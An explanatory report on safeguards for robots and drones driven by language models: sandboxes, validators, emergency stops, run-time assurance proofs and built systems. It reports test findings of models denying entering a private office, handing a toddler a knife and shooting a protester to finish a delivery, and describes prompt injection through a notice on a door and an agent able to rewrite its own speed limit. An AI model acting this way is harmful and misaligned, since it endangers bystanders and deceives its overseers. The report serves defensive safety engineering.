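# Sandboxes, command validators and emergency stops for robots and drones controlled by language models

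## How a language model controls a robot or drone, and where safeguards can sit

Language models now control drones, robot dogs, robot arms and humanoids. A language model is an AI system that takes in text and produces text, and current versions also take in images. Other software turns the model's output into commands that move the machine. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) likens the model to a puppeteer working a robot's body from the cloud. The robot needs only a connection and an update that gives the model access to its sensors and motors, not new sensors or onboard processors.

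Engineers place three safeguards around a language model that controls a robot or drone. A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which programs, files, networks and machine functions the model or its code can reach. A *validator* is a separate component that allows, changes or refuses each command the model proposes before it reaches the machine. An *emergency stop*, popularly called a "kill switch", brings the machine to a safe state on demand.

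### From request to motor

Suppose an operator types "inspect the far door and come back" to a robot dog in a warehouse. The request goes first to the harness, the software loop that passes requests and sensor reports to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. The harness adds the latest camera frame and a list of the functions the model may call, then sends everything to the model, which usually runs in a data centre. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is far too large to run on board a robot, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The model returns a tool call, which is a function name with its values filled in, such as "walk forward at 0.5 metres per second for four seconds". It may also return a short program that makes many such calls.

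The harness passes the call to middleware, the software that carries messages between programs on and around the machine. Many ground robots use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which is a set of open-source libraries rather than an operating system. It lets separate programs, such as a camera driver, a mapper and a route planner, publish messages and receive one another's. Many drones use MAVLink, a format for messages between a ground station and the aircraft, such as commands to take off or go to a position and reports of battery level. Both carry a well-formed command that would send the machine into a wall just as they carry any other command.

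The message ends at the onboard controller. On a drone, this is firmware such as ArduPilot or PX4, which sends commands directly to the motors and keeps the aircraft level without pilot input. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) compares it to the part of the brain that keeps a person breathing during sleep. On a robot dog, a gait policy often does this job. It is a neural network trained to walk, and it turns a requested speed and heading into coordinated joint movements. After the dog takes a few steps, the harness sends a new camera frame to the model for the next decision. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into planning, translation, execution and feedback. The feedback lets the model detect a failed step and revise its plan.

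### What current models can do with a body

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran its first robot-dog experiment, described in its *Project Fetch* (2025). Eight employees, none of them roboticists, split into two teams and tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. On the tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude could not yet do the work alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, the model needed 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. The model still could not nudge the ball back with any precision.

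The drone equivalent is Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, in which models wrote the code for a drone to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs split the job into five sub-tasks and set a baseline for each using algorithms its staff wrote with help from coding agents. Claude Fable 5, the best of 15 models, passed the baseline on four sub-tasks in its best runs and three on average. It was weakest at building a map from video, which caused the real drone to fly into a wall where the model had predicted a doorway.

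*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised five times on each of ten tasks, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

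These are simulation results, but general models also do well on physical arms. On Artificial Analysis' earlier test with robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the evaluation company Playground now ranks language models first and second in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed only for robots. Playground still describes robots as slow and most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

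### Commands, code and direct motions

How much a validator can check depends on what the model outputs. In the oldest arrangement, the model chooses high-level commands. Williams describes Google's 2022 SayCan system, in which a language model broke "clean up a spill" into steps such as finding a rag and going to the spill, and other software worked out the movements. Commands like these suit a validator because the functions are few, their values have units, and an engineer can write the rules in advance, such as a maximum walking speed or a ban on entering a certain room. The validator also needs the robot's position and sensor readings because, as Huang and colleagues point out, "move forward" is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

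A model that writes control code is harder to check, because its program may run for minutes without further input from the model, and its commands depend on sensor values that are not available when a validator reads the source. The practical solution is to check each call as the running program makes it. This works only if the sandbox blocks every other route from the program to the motors.

Some models skip both and output motions directly, as gripper positions or joint torques. A validator can check each number against a limit on speed, force or reach, but it can't determine the motion's purpose from those numbers. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt, flow and trajectory are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

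Until recently, direct control by a language model hardly worked, which was reassuring. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) compared several kinds of control. When models sent motion commands straight to a simulated arm in a kitchen, the best one completed 5.5 per cent of its tasks. Success rose sharply when a vision-language-action model proposed each movement and the language model only accepted, changed or replaced it. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm motions. No model in the study got the G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor.

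By autumn the results for robot arms had changed. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra, giving gripper positions directly, briefly topped a robot-control benchmark ahead of specialised models. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of trials when it produced the motions itself, but in only 25 per cent when it picked from a menu of predefined motions, even though the menu test was easier. The size of the gap means little because the tests differed and the robot came from one vendor. But if models keep doing better when they produce the motions themselves, developers will have a reason to prefer that kind of output, and its purpose is the hardest for a validator to judge.

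### Seconds for the model, milliseconds for the controller

A language model takes seconds to respond. Berman and colleagues estimate that driving a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while each model computed its answer, so the models' scores for direct control are an upper bound on how well they could control a robot that keeps moving. The delay matters less for a fixed arm, which doesn't have to keep its balance. Williams also describes Astra pausing for seconds before each movement, and researchers have measured the same kind of delay in flight trials.

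A dog trotting at one metre per second covers 2.5 to 5 metres in that time. In the first Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot to go forward at one metre per second for five seconds, overlooking the other team's table less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and powered it off before it hit anything. Claude had written most of the control program, but a human made the arithmetic error, and the command was well formed. A validator that compared the commanded distance with the free distance measured by the robot's lidar, its laser range sensor, could have refused the command at once. A model looking at the next camera frame might have responded only after a collision.

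### Four sources of danger

The most common danger is probably the model's own mistakes. Berman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real robot dog around an office. The model identified a small trash can, wrongly judged it to be out of the way, and walked the dog into it. The robot dragged the can for a couple of metres before someone stopped it. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mistook its target's reflection in a glass door for the target and steered toward the glass.

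A model that gives safe answers in text can still act unsafely when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, once as written hypotheticals and once in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written versions. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these are not rates for ordinary use. The denials do suggest that an operator should rely on the robot's sensors and logs, rather than the model's account, to establish what the robot did.

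Bad judgement can do harm even when the model reads the scene correctly. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, asked models to deliver a package using a simulated robot that also had a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. If the list of available functions had not included firing the gun, no model could have shot anyone.

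Malicious requests are a separate problem because the model may do exactly what the operator wants. In the RoboHarm test, two general models and one specialised robot model controlled real two-armed robots and were ordered to carry out five hazardous tasks. Downing (2026), in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, reports that plain requests were enough to get the models to attempt these tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task, according to Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*. Barez recounts that researchers have also persuaded robot-controlling models to perform dangerous acts.

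In a prompt injection, someone other than the operator hides instructions in text or images that the model reads, and the model may follow them as if the operator had given them. The instructions could be on a notice taped to the far door, for example. Screening the operator's request would not catch them, since the request was harmless.

Sensors and communication links can also fail, or an attacker can tamper with them. A dirty lens or a dropped connection leaves the model working from outdated or false information. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) adds that robots relying on a model in the cloud expose their communications to attackers, who could send their own motion commands or edit a warning sign out of the camera image.

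### Why a physical action differs from a wrong answer

A robot cannot undo a blow or a spill of boiling water the way a chatbot can correct a wrong answer in its next message. Some harm is also delayed. Sinha and colleagues mention a blanket left on a space heater, which may start a fire long after the robot has moved on, when stopping the robot would no longer help.

Stopping a robot or drone can itself do damage. A drone whose motors stop in the air falls. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, a humanoid that received no commands collapsed to the ground, and engineers have measured falls caused by stops in real walking robots. An emergency stop therefore needs both a trigger and a safe state to bring the machine to, such as an arm at rest, a humanoid standing in balance, or a drone on the ground.

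### Where each safeguard sits

The door inspection gives each safeguard a place on the path.

| Point on the path | What happens there | Timescale | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and harness | The model reads a camera frame and picks the next step | Seconds | Sandbox |
| Tool call or running program | "Walk forward at 0.5 m/s for 4 s" | Seconds for a tool call, much less for a program | Validator |
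| Middleware | A ROS 2 or MAVLink message carries the command | Usually milliseconds | Validator, or sandbox rules on who may send what |
| Onboard controller | Software computes joint or rotor commands | Hundredths of a second or less | Controlled emergency stop |
| Motor power | Current drives the motors | Near-immediate | Motor cut |

The sandbox surrounds the model, its code and usually the harness. To inspect a door, the model needs to move the robot dog and look through its camera, but it doesn't need access to the internet, the controller's settings or the function that installs new firmware. The simplest way to block everything else is an allow-list, which names the only functions the model may call.

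A validator placed just after the tool call can compare the command with the operator's request, but it may miss commands that reach the middleware from other programs. One placed just above the onboard controller can intercept every command, including those from code the model wrote an hour earlier, but it may have only speeds and positions to check. A person can also act as the validator. In the second Project Fetch, a researcher approved Claude's commands, at a pace that suits programming a robot far better than driving one. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect pressure to remove this kind of approval as models improve. They cite coding agents, where people at first approved nearly every tool call but within months let the models work with little intervention.

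The emergency stop belongs in the onboard controller or the power supply. A stop request that passes through the model takes seconds, and it fails if the model, the harness or the link fails. Barez argues for "safety layers that don’t depend on the AI being right", among them a physical brake. A motor cut, which immediately removes power from the motors, comes closest to such a brake, but it makes a flying drone fall. A controlled stop can land the drone instead, but only while the flight controller, sensors and battery still work.

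## What theory can guarantee about an untrusted controller

Nobody can prove that a language model will always send a robot safe commands. The same request can produce different commands, and no engineer can test every scene the camera might show. Control engineers have had the same difficulty for decades with complicated flight software and human operators. Their usual answer is run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller while the machine is running and overrides it with a backup when necessary. Engineers then prove properties of the monitor and backup rather than of the controller.

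The resulting guarantee is that the machine stays within certain limits whatever the controller requests, as long as certain assumptions hold. It does not cover whether the machine also does its job.

### Simplex

The best-known form of run-time assurance is Simplex, which Lui Sha set out in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

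Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. The fast program runs first, in an environment that lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item. A short checker then reads the result once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

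Robot commands are harder to check than sorted lists, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha therefore uses a weaker test. The monitor predicts the state each command would put the machine in, and rejects the command only if that state might be unstable. Any other command gets "the benefit of doubt", so a drone using Simplex may still deliver a parcel to the wrong house.

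Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight control software. The normal controller is new and complex. The secondary controller uses control laws that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. On a drone commanded by a language model, the model takes the place of the complex controller, and the autopilot's "hold position" or "land" mode can serve as the simple one.

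According to Sha, this design requires proof that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have allowed for. Protection from corruption matters most with a model that writes code. If the model's program can edit the monitor's speed limit, the proof no longer applies to the machine, so a Simplex design around a language model also needs a sandbox.

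### The aviation standard

Aviation has a standard for this design, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), from the American standards organisation ASTM. It is usually known by its number, F3269, and first appeared in 2017. The standard uses the term "complex function" for the untrusted part, which can be a human or any hardware or software not developed under accepted aviation practices, including machine learning.

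Four trusted parts surround the complex function. An input manager checks that sensor readings are consistent with one another. A safety monitor uses those readings to detect when the aircraft is heading out of bounds. A switch then disconnects the complex function and connects a recovery function, which might return the aircraft to level flight or land it.

F3269 limits a run-time assurance system's coverage to conditions in which both its monitor and its recovery function work. A monitor that first detects a wall at 8 metres doesn't help if the drone needs 11 metres to stop. The standard also counts any breach of the predefined bounds as a failure of the system. A bad command from the language model therefore doesn't excuse a crash, since the system exists to cope with bad commands.

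The 2017 edition warned against false alarms, which undermine users' confidence. It also suggested treating repeated recoveries in one mission as a sign that the complex function was not working properly. This second suggestion suits language models well, because a model that regains control after a recovery may send the same command again.

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) applies the principle of F3269 to a language model commanding an aircraft, treating the model as an "untrustworthy commander". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also recommends Simplex for machines controlled by large general-purpose networks, because realistic systems still cannot be completely verified.

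### Switching in time

A backup helps only if it takes over early enough. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022), in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, identify this as a central difficulty in Simplex design. For a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, the distance it needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time from the moment the danger is detectable to the moment braking begins, and a is its deceleration. The v·t term is the distance it covers before braking starts, and v²/(2a) is the distance it covers while braking. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the braking part is always 10 metres. The reaction time determines the rest.

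| Reaction time | Distance needed from 10 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 4 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 11 m | 5.8 m/s |
| 1 s | 20 m | 3.1 m/s |
| 3 s | 40 m | 1.3 m/s |
| 5 s | 60 m | 0.8 m/s |

The language models that Berman and colleagues tested typically took three seconds to respond. A safety check that waits for the model therefore comes too late at any useful flying speed, unless the drone keeps 40 metres away from everything. A slow model can still choose where to fly if a faster program does the checking.

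t includes other delays besides the monitor's computing time. Under the 2017 edition of F3269, designers add up the delays in the sensors and input manager, in the monitor and switch, and before the recovery function acts. They then set a "soft limit" far enough inside the hard limit to allow for the total. The drone needs more room around moving obstacles. Braking from 10 metres per second takes 2 seconds, so a person walking towards the drone at 1.5 metres per second covers about 3 metres before it stops if the reaction time is 0.1 seconds, and 7.5 metres if it is 3 seconds.

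The formula doesn't work for a walking humanoid, which has to keep its balance while it slows down. Researchers have trained a monitor to estimate whether such a robot can still stop safely.

### What NASA's proof needs

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, wrote Simplex out as a formal program and proved its safety in PVS, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. "UAS" stands for unmanned aircraft systems. The researchers, most of them at NASA, describe the whole system as a loop:

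((?M ; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M ; β))*

Here α is the untrusted controller, β is the backup and M is the condition that the monitor tests. The untrusted controller runs while M is true, and the backup runs when M is false. The asterisk means that this repeats any number of times. The term m(α) means that the monitor checks M at least once every τ seconds rather than continuously, so the untrusted controller may run for up to τ seconds after M has become false.

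To prove that a safety property S always holds, an engineer chooses a condition G, which describes the states the backup can cope with, and then proves three statements:

- At the start, S is true, and either M or G is true.
- From any safe state, every monitored run of the untrusted controller keeps S true, and if M is false at the end of the run, G is true.
- From any state where G is true, the backup keeps S true for as long as it runs.

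The proof treats the untrusted controller as a black box, so it is relevant to language models. However, the second statement needs a bound on how much harm the black box can do in τ seconds. In the paper's examples, that bound comes from a maximum speed. A language model can write any number in the speed field of a tool call, so trusted software below the model has to enforce the maximum.

In one of NASA's examples, an aircraft flies inside a circle surrounded by a warning band. When it leaves the circle, the backup turns it to face the centre and then flies it straight back. The proof shows that the aircraft never leaves the band if the band's width is at least τ·√(Vx² + Vy²) + 2R, where τ is the time between the monitor's samples, Vx and Vy are the maximum speeds in two directions, and R is the largest turning radius. With maximum speeds of 10 metres per second in each direction and a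 turn rate of half a radian (about 29 degrees) per second, the proof requires a band 58 metres wide if the monitor samples every 0.1 seconds, and 99 metres wide if it samples every 3 seconds.

While working on the proof, the researchers also found requirements that a designer might have missed. With the same figures, the inner circle needs a radius of more than 80 metres. In a smaller circle, the aircraft could loop around the centre without ever pointing at it, and the backup would have no straight path home. In another example, in which one drone follows another, the researchers could complete the proof only after setting an upper limit on τ.

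The example's equations contain no wind, and Slagel and colleagues leave aside the many difficulties of deploying run-time assurance in an industrial system. A computer-checked proof rules out mistakes in reasoning from the equations to the conclusion, but it can't show that the equations describe a particular aircraft.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches all control to the backup at once. A filter based on a control barrier function instead changes each command only as much as needed to keep the system safe.

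The engineer first defines a function h(x), where x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. States with h(x) ≥ 0 are safe. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant (it has nothing to do with the α in NASA's program). When h is large, the machine may approach the limit quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of approach shrinks with it, and at h = 0 the machine may not go any closer. Llanes and colleagues write the choice of command as a small optimisation problem: among all the commands that satisfy the condition, take the one nearest to the command the controller requested.

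For example, a wheeled robot might have to stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall, with a filter that can set its speed directly. If D is the robot's distance from the wall in metres, then h = D − 0.5. Driving towards the wall at speed v makes h fall at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(D − 0.5). With α = 1 per second, the robot's maximum approach speed is 1 metre per second at 1.5 metres from the wall and 0.2 metres per second at 0.7 metres. If the language model requests 0.8 metres per second, the filter passes the command unchanged at 1.5 metres and reduces it to the limit at 0.7 metres. The filter never restricts driving away from the wall.

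The robot can't cross the line because h never falls below h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is the starting value of h, and this curve never reaches zero. A robot that starts 1.5 metres from the wall and always drives at the highest permitted speed is 0.87 metres away after one second and 0.55 metres away after three.

This example assumes the robot can change speed as fast as the filter requires. With α = 1, it never has to brake harder than 1 metre per second squared. With α = 4, it could approach at 4 metres per second from the same place but would have to brake at 16 metres per second squared, which most wheeled robots can't do. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states the general requirement that the machine's available controls must be able to keep it inside the safe set. This is harder for drones, because a hovering drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. Llanes and colleagues show that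 the standard condition fails for a drone in level hover.

One solution is to build h from a backup manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, count a state as safe if the backup, started there, would keep the aircraft within its limits until it reached a steady condition. Software simulates the backup repeatedly during the flight. It passes the pilot's commands through when the aircraft is far from a limit, blends them with the backup's commands when the aircraft is close to one, and uses only the backup's commands at the limit.

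In September 2024 the researchers tested this method with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. A human pilot tried to break the limits, much as a faulty or hijacked language model might. The system passed all 14 test points over five flights. In the altitude test it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. For g-force, the software capped the pilot's command at 4 g, but the aircraft exceeded the cap by fractions of a g because it responded to commands with a delay. This overshoot was impossible under the researchers' simplified equations.

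The same method had earlier stopped a quadrotor drone flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour before it crossed a geofence, a virtual boundary enforced by software. So the method works on real aircraft at high speed, but a designer should add a margin for differences between the mathematical model and the real machine.

### Reachability checks

A reachability check looks further ahead. For each proposed plan, software calculates every position the robot could reach, given the uncertainty in its motion, and compares this region with the obstacles. The rule is

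R(k) ∩ O = ∅ for every step k until the robot has stopped

where R(k) is the set of positions the robot could occupy at step k, O is the space that obstacles occupy, and ∅ means that the two have nothing in common. Suppose a plan moves the robot forward at 0.5 metres per second for one second. If its speed may be wrong by 10 per cent and its starting position by 5 centimetres, its front could end up anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60 metres ahead. A box 0.58 metres ahead leads to a refusal, although the robot would miss it if everything went to plan.

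In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) used such a check on plans from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They tested it on a simulated wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, and on a small real car. They calculated the reachable regions from 600 recorded steps of movement in an empty space instead of from equations of motion. When a region touched an obstacle, the software adjusted the plan. If it could not find a safe version in time, the robot continued with its previous safe plan, which ended in a stop.

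The proof starts from the fact that the robot can initially stay where it is. At every later step, it has either a new plan that has passed the check or an old one that passed earlier and ends with the robot at rest. A bad answer from the model can therefore stop the robot but not cause a collision. For the TurtleBot3, the researchers report six combinations of obstacles and planning steps, with no collisions in any of them. Each check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, while the model could deliver at most 1.5 plans a second.

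The proof assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot senses all of them instantly. In the test with a real car, ten motion-capture cameras around the laboratory tracked the car's position. A robot dog in a warehouse can't rely on those assumptions or on such a camera system.

Reachability checks can run fast enough for flight. Llanes and colleagues calculated the reachable region for a pair of quadrotors in less than 5 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, and updated the commands 100 times a second. They did this by restricting each drone to a vertical plane and replacing the exact region with a larger box that was easier to calculate. Using the larger box is safe, but it causes the validator to block some safe commands (false refusals).

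### Temporal-logic rules

Some rules concern the order of events. "Do not enter the laboratory until someone gives permission" is an example, and no single command is enough to show whether the robot has broken it. Temporal logic is a notation for rules of this kind. In it, the laboratory rule reads

¬enter W permit

where ¬ means "not" and W means "until, or for ever if the second event never happens". Software can turn the rule into a monitor with two states, waiting and permitted. In the waiting state it refuses any command that would take the robot into the laboratory. Once permission arrives, it moves to the permitted state and stays there.

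Rules about what must eventually happen are harder to enforce. The formula G(low battery → F docked) means that whenever the battery is low, the robot must eventually dock. No finite record can show that the robot has broken this rule, since it might still dock later. For a monitor to be useful, the rule needs a deadline, such as "within two minutes".

Language models can help write these rules. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, describes work by Cohen and Peled in which a model turned plain-English requirements into monitors through repeated prompting and checking. Ferrando argues that people must still vet the result, because a subtle error in a rule would undermine the guarantee. Ferrando also warns that querying a model during operation may be too slow for a real-time monitor. Using the model only to write the rules is safer than including it in the running monitor.

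Other systems, such as RoboGuard, a validator for ground robots, apply temporal rules to the model's own plans. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) extends rule monitoring to groups of robots that a language model directs. Some of those rules, such as a shared resource budget, apply to the whole group. The group could exceed that budget even if each robot obeyed its own limits.

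### What every guarantee assumes

All of these methods depend on correct sensing. If the lidar didn't detect a glass door, the wheeled robot's barrier function would use the distance to whatever is behind the glass, and the filter would approve a collision. Temporal-logic monitors have the same problem, because a program has to determine from sensor data whether the robot is about to enter the laboratory. F3269's input manager catches readings that contradict one another, but it can't reveal an obstacle that no sensor detects. A monitor that uses the same camera as the language model fails along with it when the lens is dirty.

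The guarantees also depend on a valid description of how the machine moves. If a wet floor halves the braking in the earlier example, the vehicle needs 21 metres to stop instead of 11, and a monitor set for 11 switches too late. Hafez and colleagues avoid hand-written equations, but their proof still requires enough recorded data to bound the robot's behaviour. Data from a dry, empty floor may not bound its behaviour on a wet floor or with a heavy load.

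A complete set of rules is harder to obtain. A filter that keeps a robot away from walls will let it drive down the stairs unless someone has written a rule about stairs. Adding rules is easy in principle. For example, Singletary and colleagues combine several limits by taking the smallest of their h values, so the filter enforces whichever limit is nearest. But rules can conflict. If a drone has a geofence ahead and a person approaching from behind, every available command may break a rule. The software by Llanes and colleagues uses the backup whenever its optimisation problem has no solution.

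The backup has to work from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. A drone can't hover on an empty battery, and landing is a poor backup over water. Even while obeying every rule the monitor checks, the language model can leave the drone without a workable backup, for example by flying a long route that leaves too little charge to return. The description of the machine's state should therefore include its remaining charge as well as its position and speed.

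### The knife and the toddler

All the rules so far concern things that sensors can measure, but many dangerous acts are hard to describe in those terms. In tests by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a model controlling a simulated robot brought a toddler a knife. The movement could be identical to handing a knife to a cook, so a rule based only on positions, speeds and forces cannot permit one and forbid the other. The rule would also need to account for what the object is, who the person is and what that person is likely to do next. Sinha and colleagues call this semantic safety and argue that the mathematical methods often fall short here. They write that describing the meaning of a scene as a set of states is extremely difficult and that listing all the common-sense rules is infeasible.

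A distance rule that suits one task can fail for another. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) gives an example for a robot that cuts with a knife, where h is the distance between the robot and the human minus a minimum of 0.1 metres. This rule is sensible for cutting. For handing things over, it would stop the robot from giving a knife to anyone, even a cook, but would not stop it from leaving the knife on a low table beside a child.

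Researchers have tried using AI models to supply the missing meaning. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), a language model proposes rules for the objects in a scene, and software turns the rules into barrier functions for a robot arm. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a language model identifies safe and unsafe areas, such as "on the floor". Other software finds those areas in the camera image and sets h to the distance from the edge of the safe area. The filter then works as before, but its rules now come from an untrusted component, and its guarantee covers only the hazards that the model has identified.

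Replacing h with a trained classifier has a similar weakness. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) reports preliminary attempts to do this for semantic rules, such as filtering inappropriate images. Several times, the classifier rated unsafe samples as safe with high confidence, so the filter did nothing. These tests used generated content, not robots, but a robot's filter would fail in the same way if its classifier mistook a toddler for an adult. Learned filters can still be useful. The one in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) accepted a rule in words and kept a robot arm away from the named object while letting it touch harmless ones. The paper reports a success rate in tests but does not prove that the arm will always follow the rule.

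Physical limits reduce the damage even when nobody has foreseen the particular mistake, which is the best reply to the objection. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², so halving its speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. A 15-kilogram robot dog has 30 joules at 2 metres per second and 7.5 at 1 metre per second, whatever caused the collision. A geofence around a nursery keeps a robot out whether it is carrying a knife or a pan of hot oil. Sinha and colleagues add that soft materials reduce the consequences when control fails.

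This reply works well for collisions but less well for the knife. A force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cut when the gripper holds a blade, and a blanket on a space heater is dangerous however slowly the robot puts it there. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the general trade-off: a safeguard can cover many situations with weak enforcement, or few situations with strong enforcement. For the toddler, strong enforcement means a crude rule, such as giving the robot no function for picking up blades, which also prevents it from helping the cook.

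## Sandboxes in systems that have been built

A sandbox for a language model that controls a robot usually has separate boundaries for code, robot functions and network access, and a wall or net can also restrict where the robot goes. Descriptions of working systems show what each boundary is designed to block. Most of the published tests measured whether the robot completed its tasks, which is weak evidence of how well a sandbox would contain code that tried to escape.

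### Isolating the model's code

A model that writes Python to move a robot arm can also write Python that reads passwords or changes the arm's settings. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that runs the model's code in a "worker" process, while a separate host process controls the arms and cameras. The worker can send the host a request to move an arm but can't access the arm directly.

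Before running any of the model's code, the worker uses two Linux features to give up most of its privileges. Landlock limits it to a few read-only folders and its own workspace, and blocks TCP connections, which carry most internet traffic. Seccomp stops it from opening other network connections, starting new programs or interfering with other processes. The harness also limits which Python modules the code may import, but Gao and colleagues don't count this as part of the boundary, since its purpose is to give clear error messages. The same sandbox ran on real two-armed robots, which succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts at nine tasks. The sandbox's one deliberate opening is for calls to the robot, so a program with no network access can still swing an arm.

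*TAMPAgent* (Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's whole working environment in a container, which gives programs their own view of files and network but shares the host computer's operating system. The container has none of the special privileges that Linux can grant it, the instructions are read-only, and there is one scratch folder for the model's files. A separate, short-lived container sets the firewall rules, so the model's container never has the right to change them.

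*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in general, warns that one flaw in the shared kernel, the core of the operating system, is enough for an escape from a container. The paper describes gVisor and Kata Containers as stronger options for generated code. gVisor handles the code's system requests in a layer above the real kernel, while Kata Containers give each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

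Sandboxing varies widely between systems. *RoboHarness* (2026) audited released code and found that OpenRUA, a harness for robot-controlling coding agents, lets the agent rewrite the robot tools in some modes. In those modes, the agent could change or remove a speed limit written into a tool. In TinyAstral, the model that controls the robot can only make fixed tool calls and has no access to files, a shell or code execution. The auditors read one version of each program without running it.

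On a drone, designers can go further and give the flight software its own processor. ModalAI's VOXL 2, a computer board for drones, runs the PX4 autopilot on one processor and cameras, networking and autonomy programs under Linux on another. According to ModalAI's *VOXL SDK Software Safety*, those programs can crash or restart while PX4 keeps flying, and PX4 falls back on its own flight modes if their commands stop. The pilot can always take manual control. This separation protects the drone if the model's software crashes, but not if it keeps sending well-formed but wrong commands, which would trigger no fallback unless the drone breached another limit, such as an optional geofence.

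### Allow-lists and permission to move

In TAMPAgent, every request to the robot goes through a gateway with an allow-list of 77 functions on the real robot and 87 in simulation. The gateway checks the contents of each request as well as the function's name. One registry generates both the list and the model's manual, so the two always match.

Most of these functions look, plan or record without moving the robot. To move an arm, the model must first submit a plan. Before each motion, trusted tools must certify every condition of that step, such as that the path is free of collisions, and a planner then grants permission for that motion only. The tools sign the paths they produce, and the system executes only signed paths, so the model can choose a path but can't write its own. On the real robot, the wheeled base moves only in straight lines of up to 1.5 metres at a time.

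The gateway never resends a request, and the model is not allowed to repeat a motion when it is unclear whether the first attempt worked. Web software often retries failed requests, but a robot that receives "move forward 1 metre" twice may end up 2 metres away.

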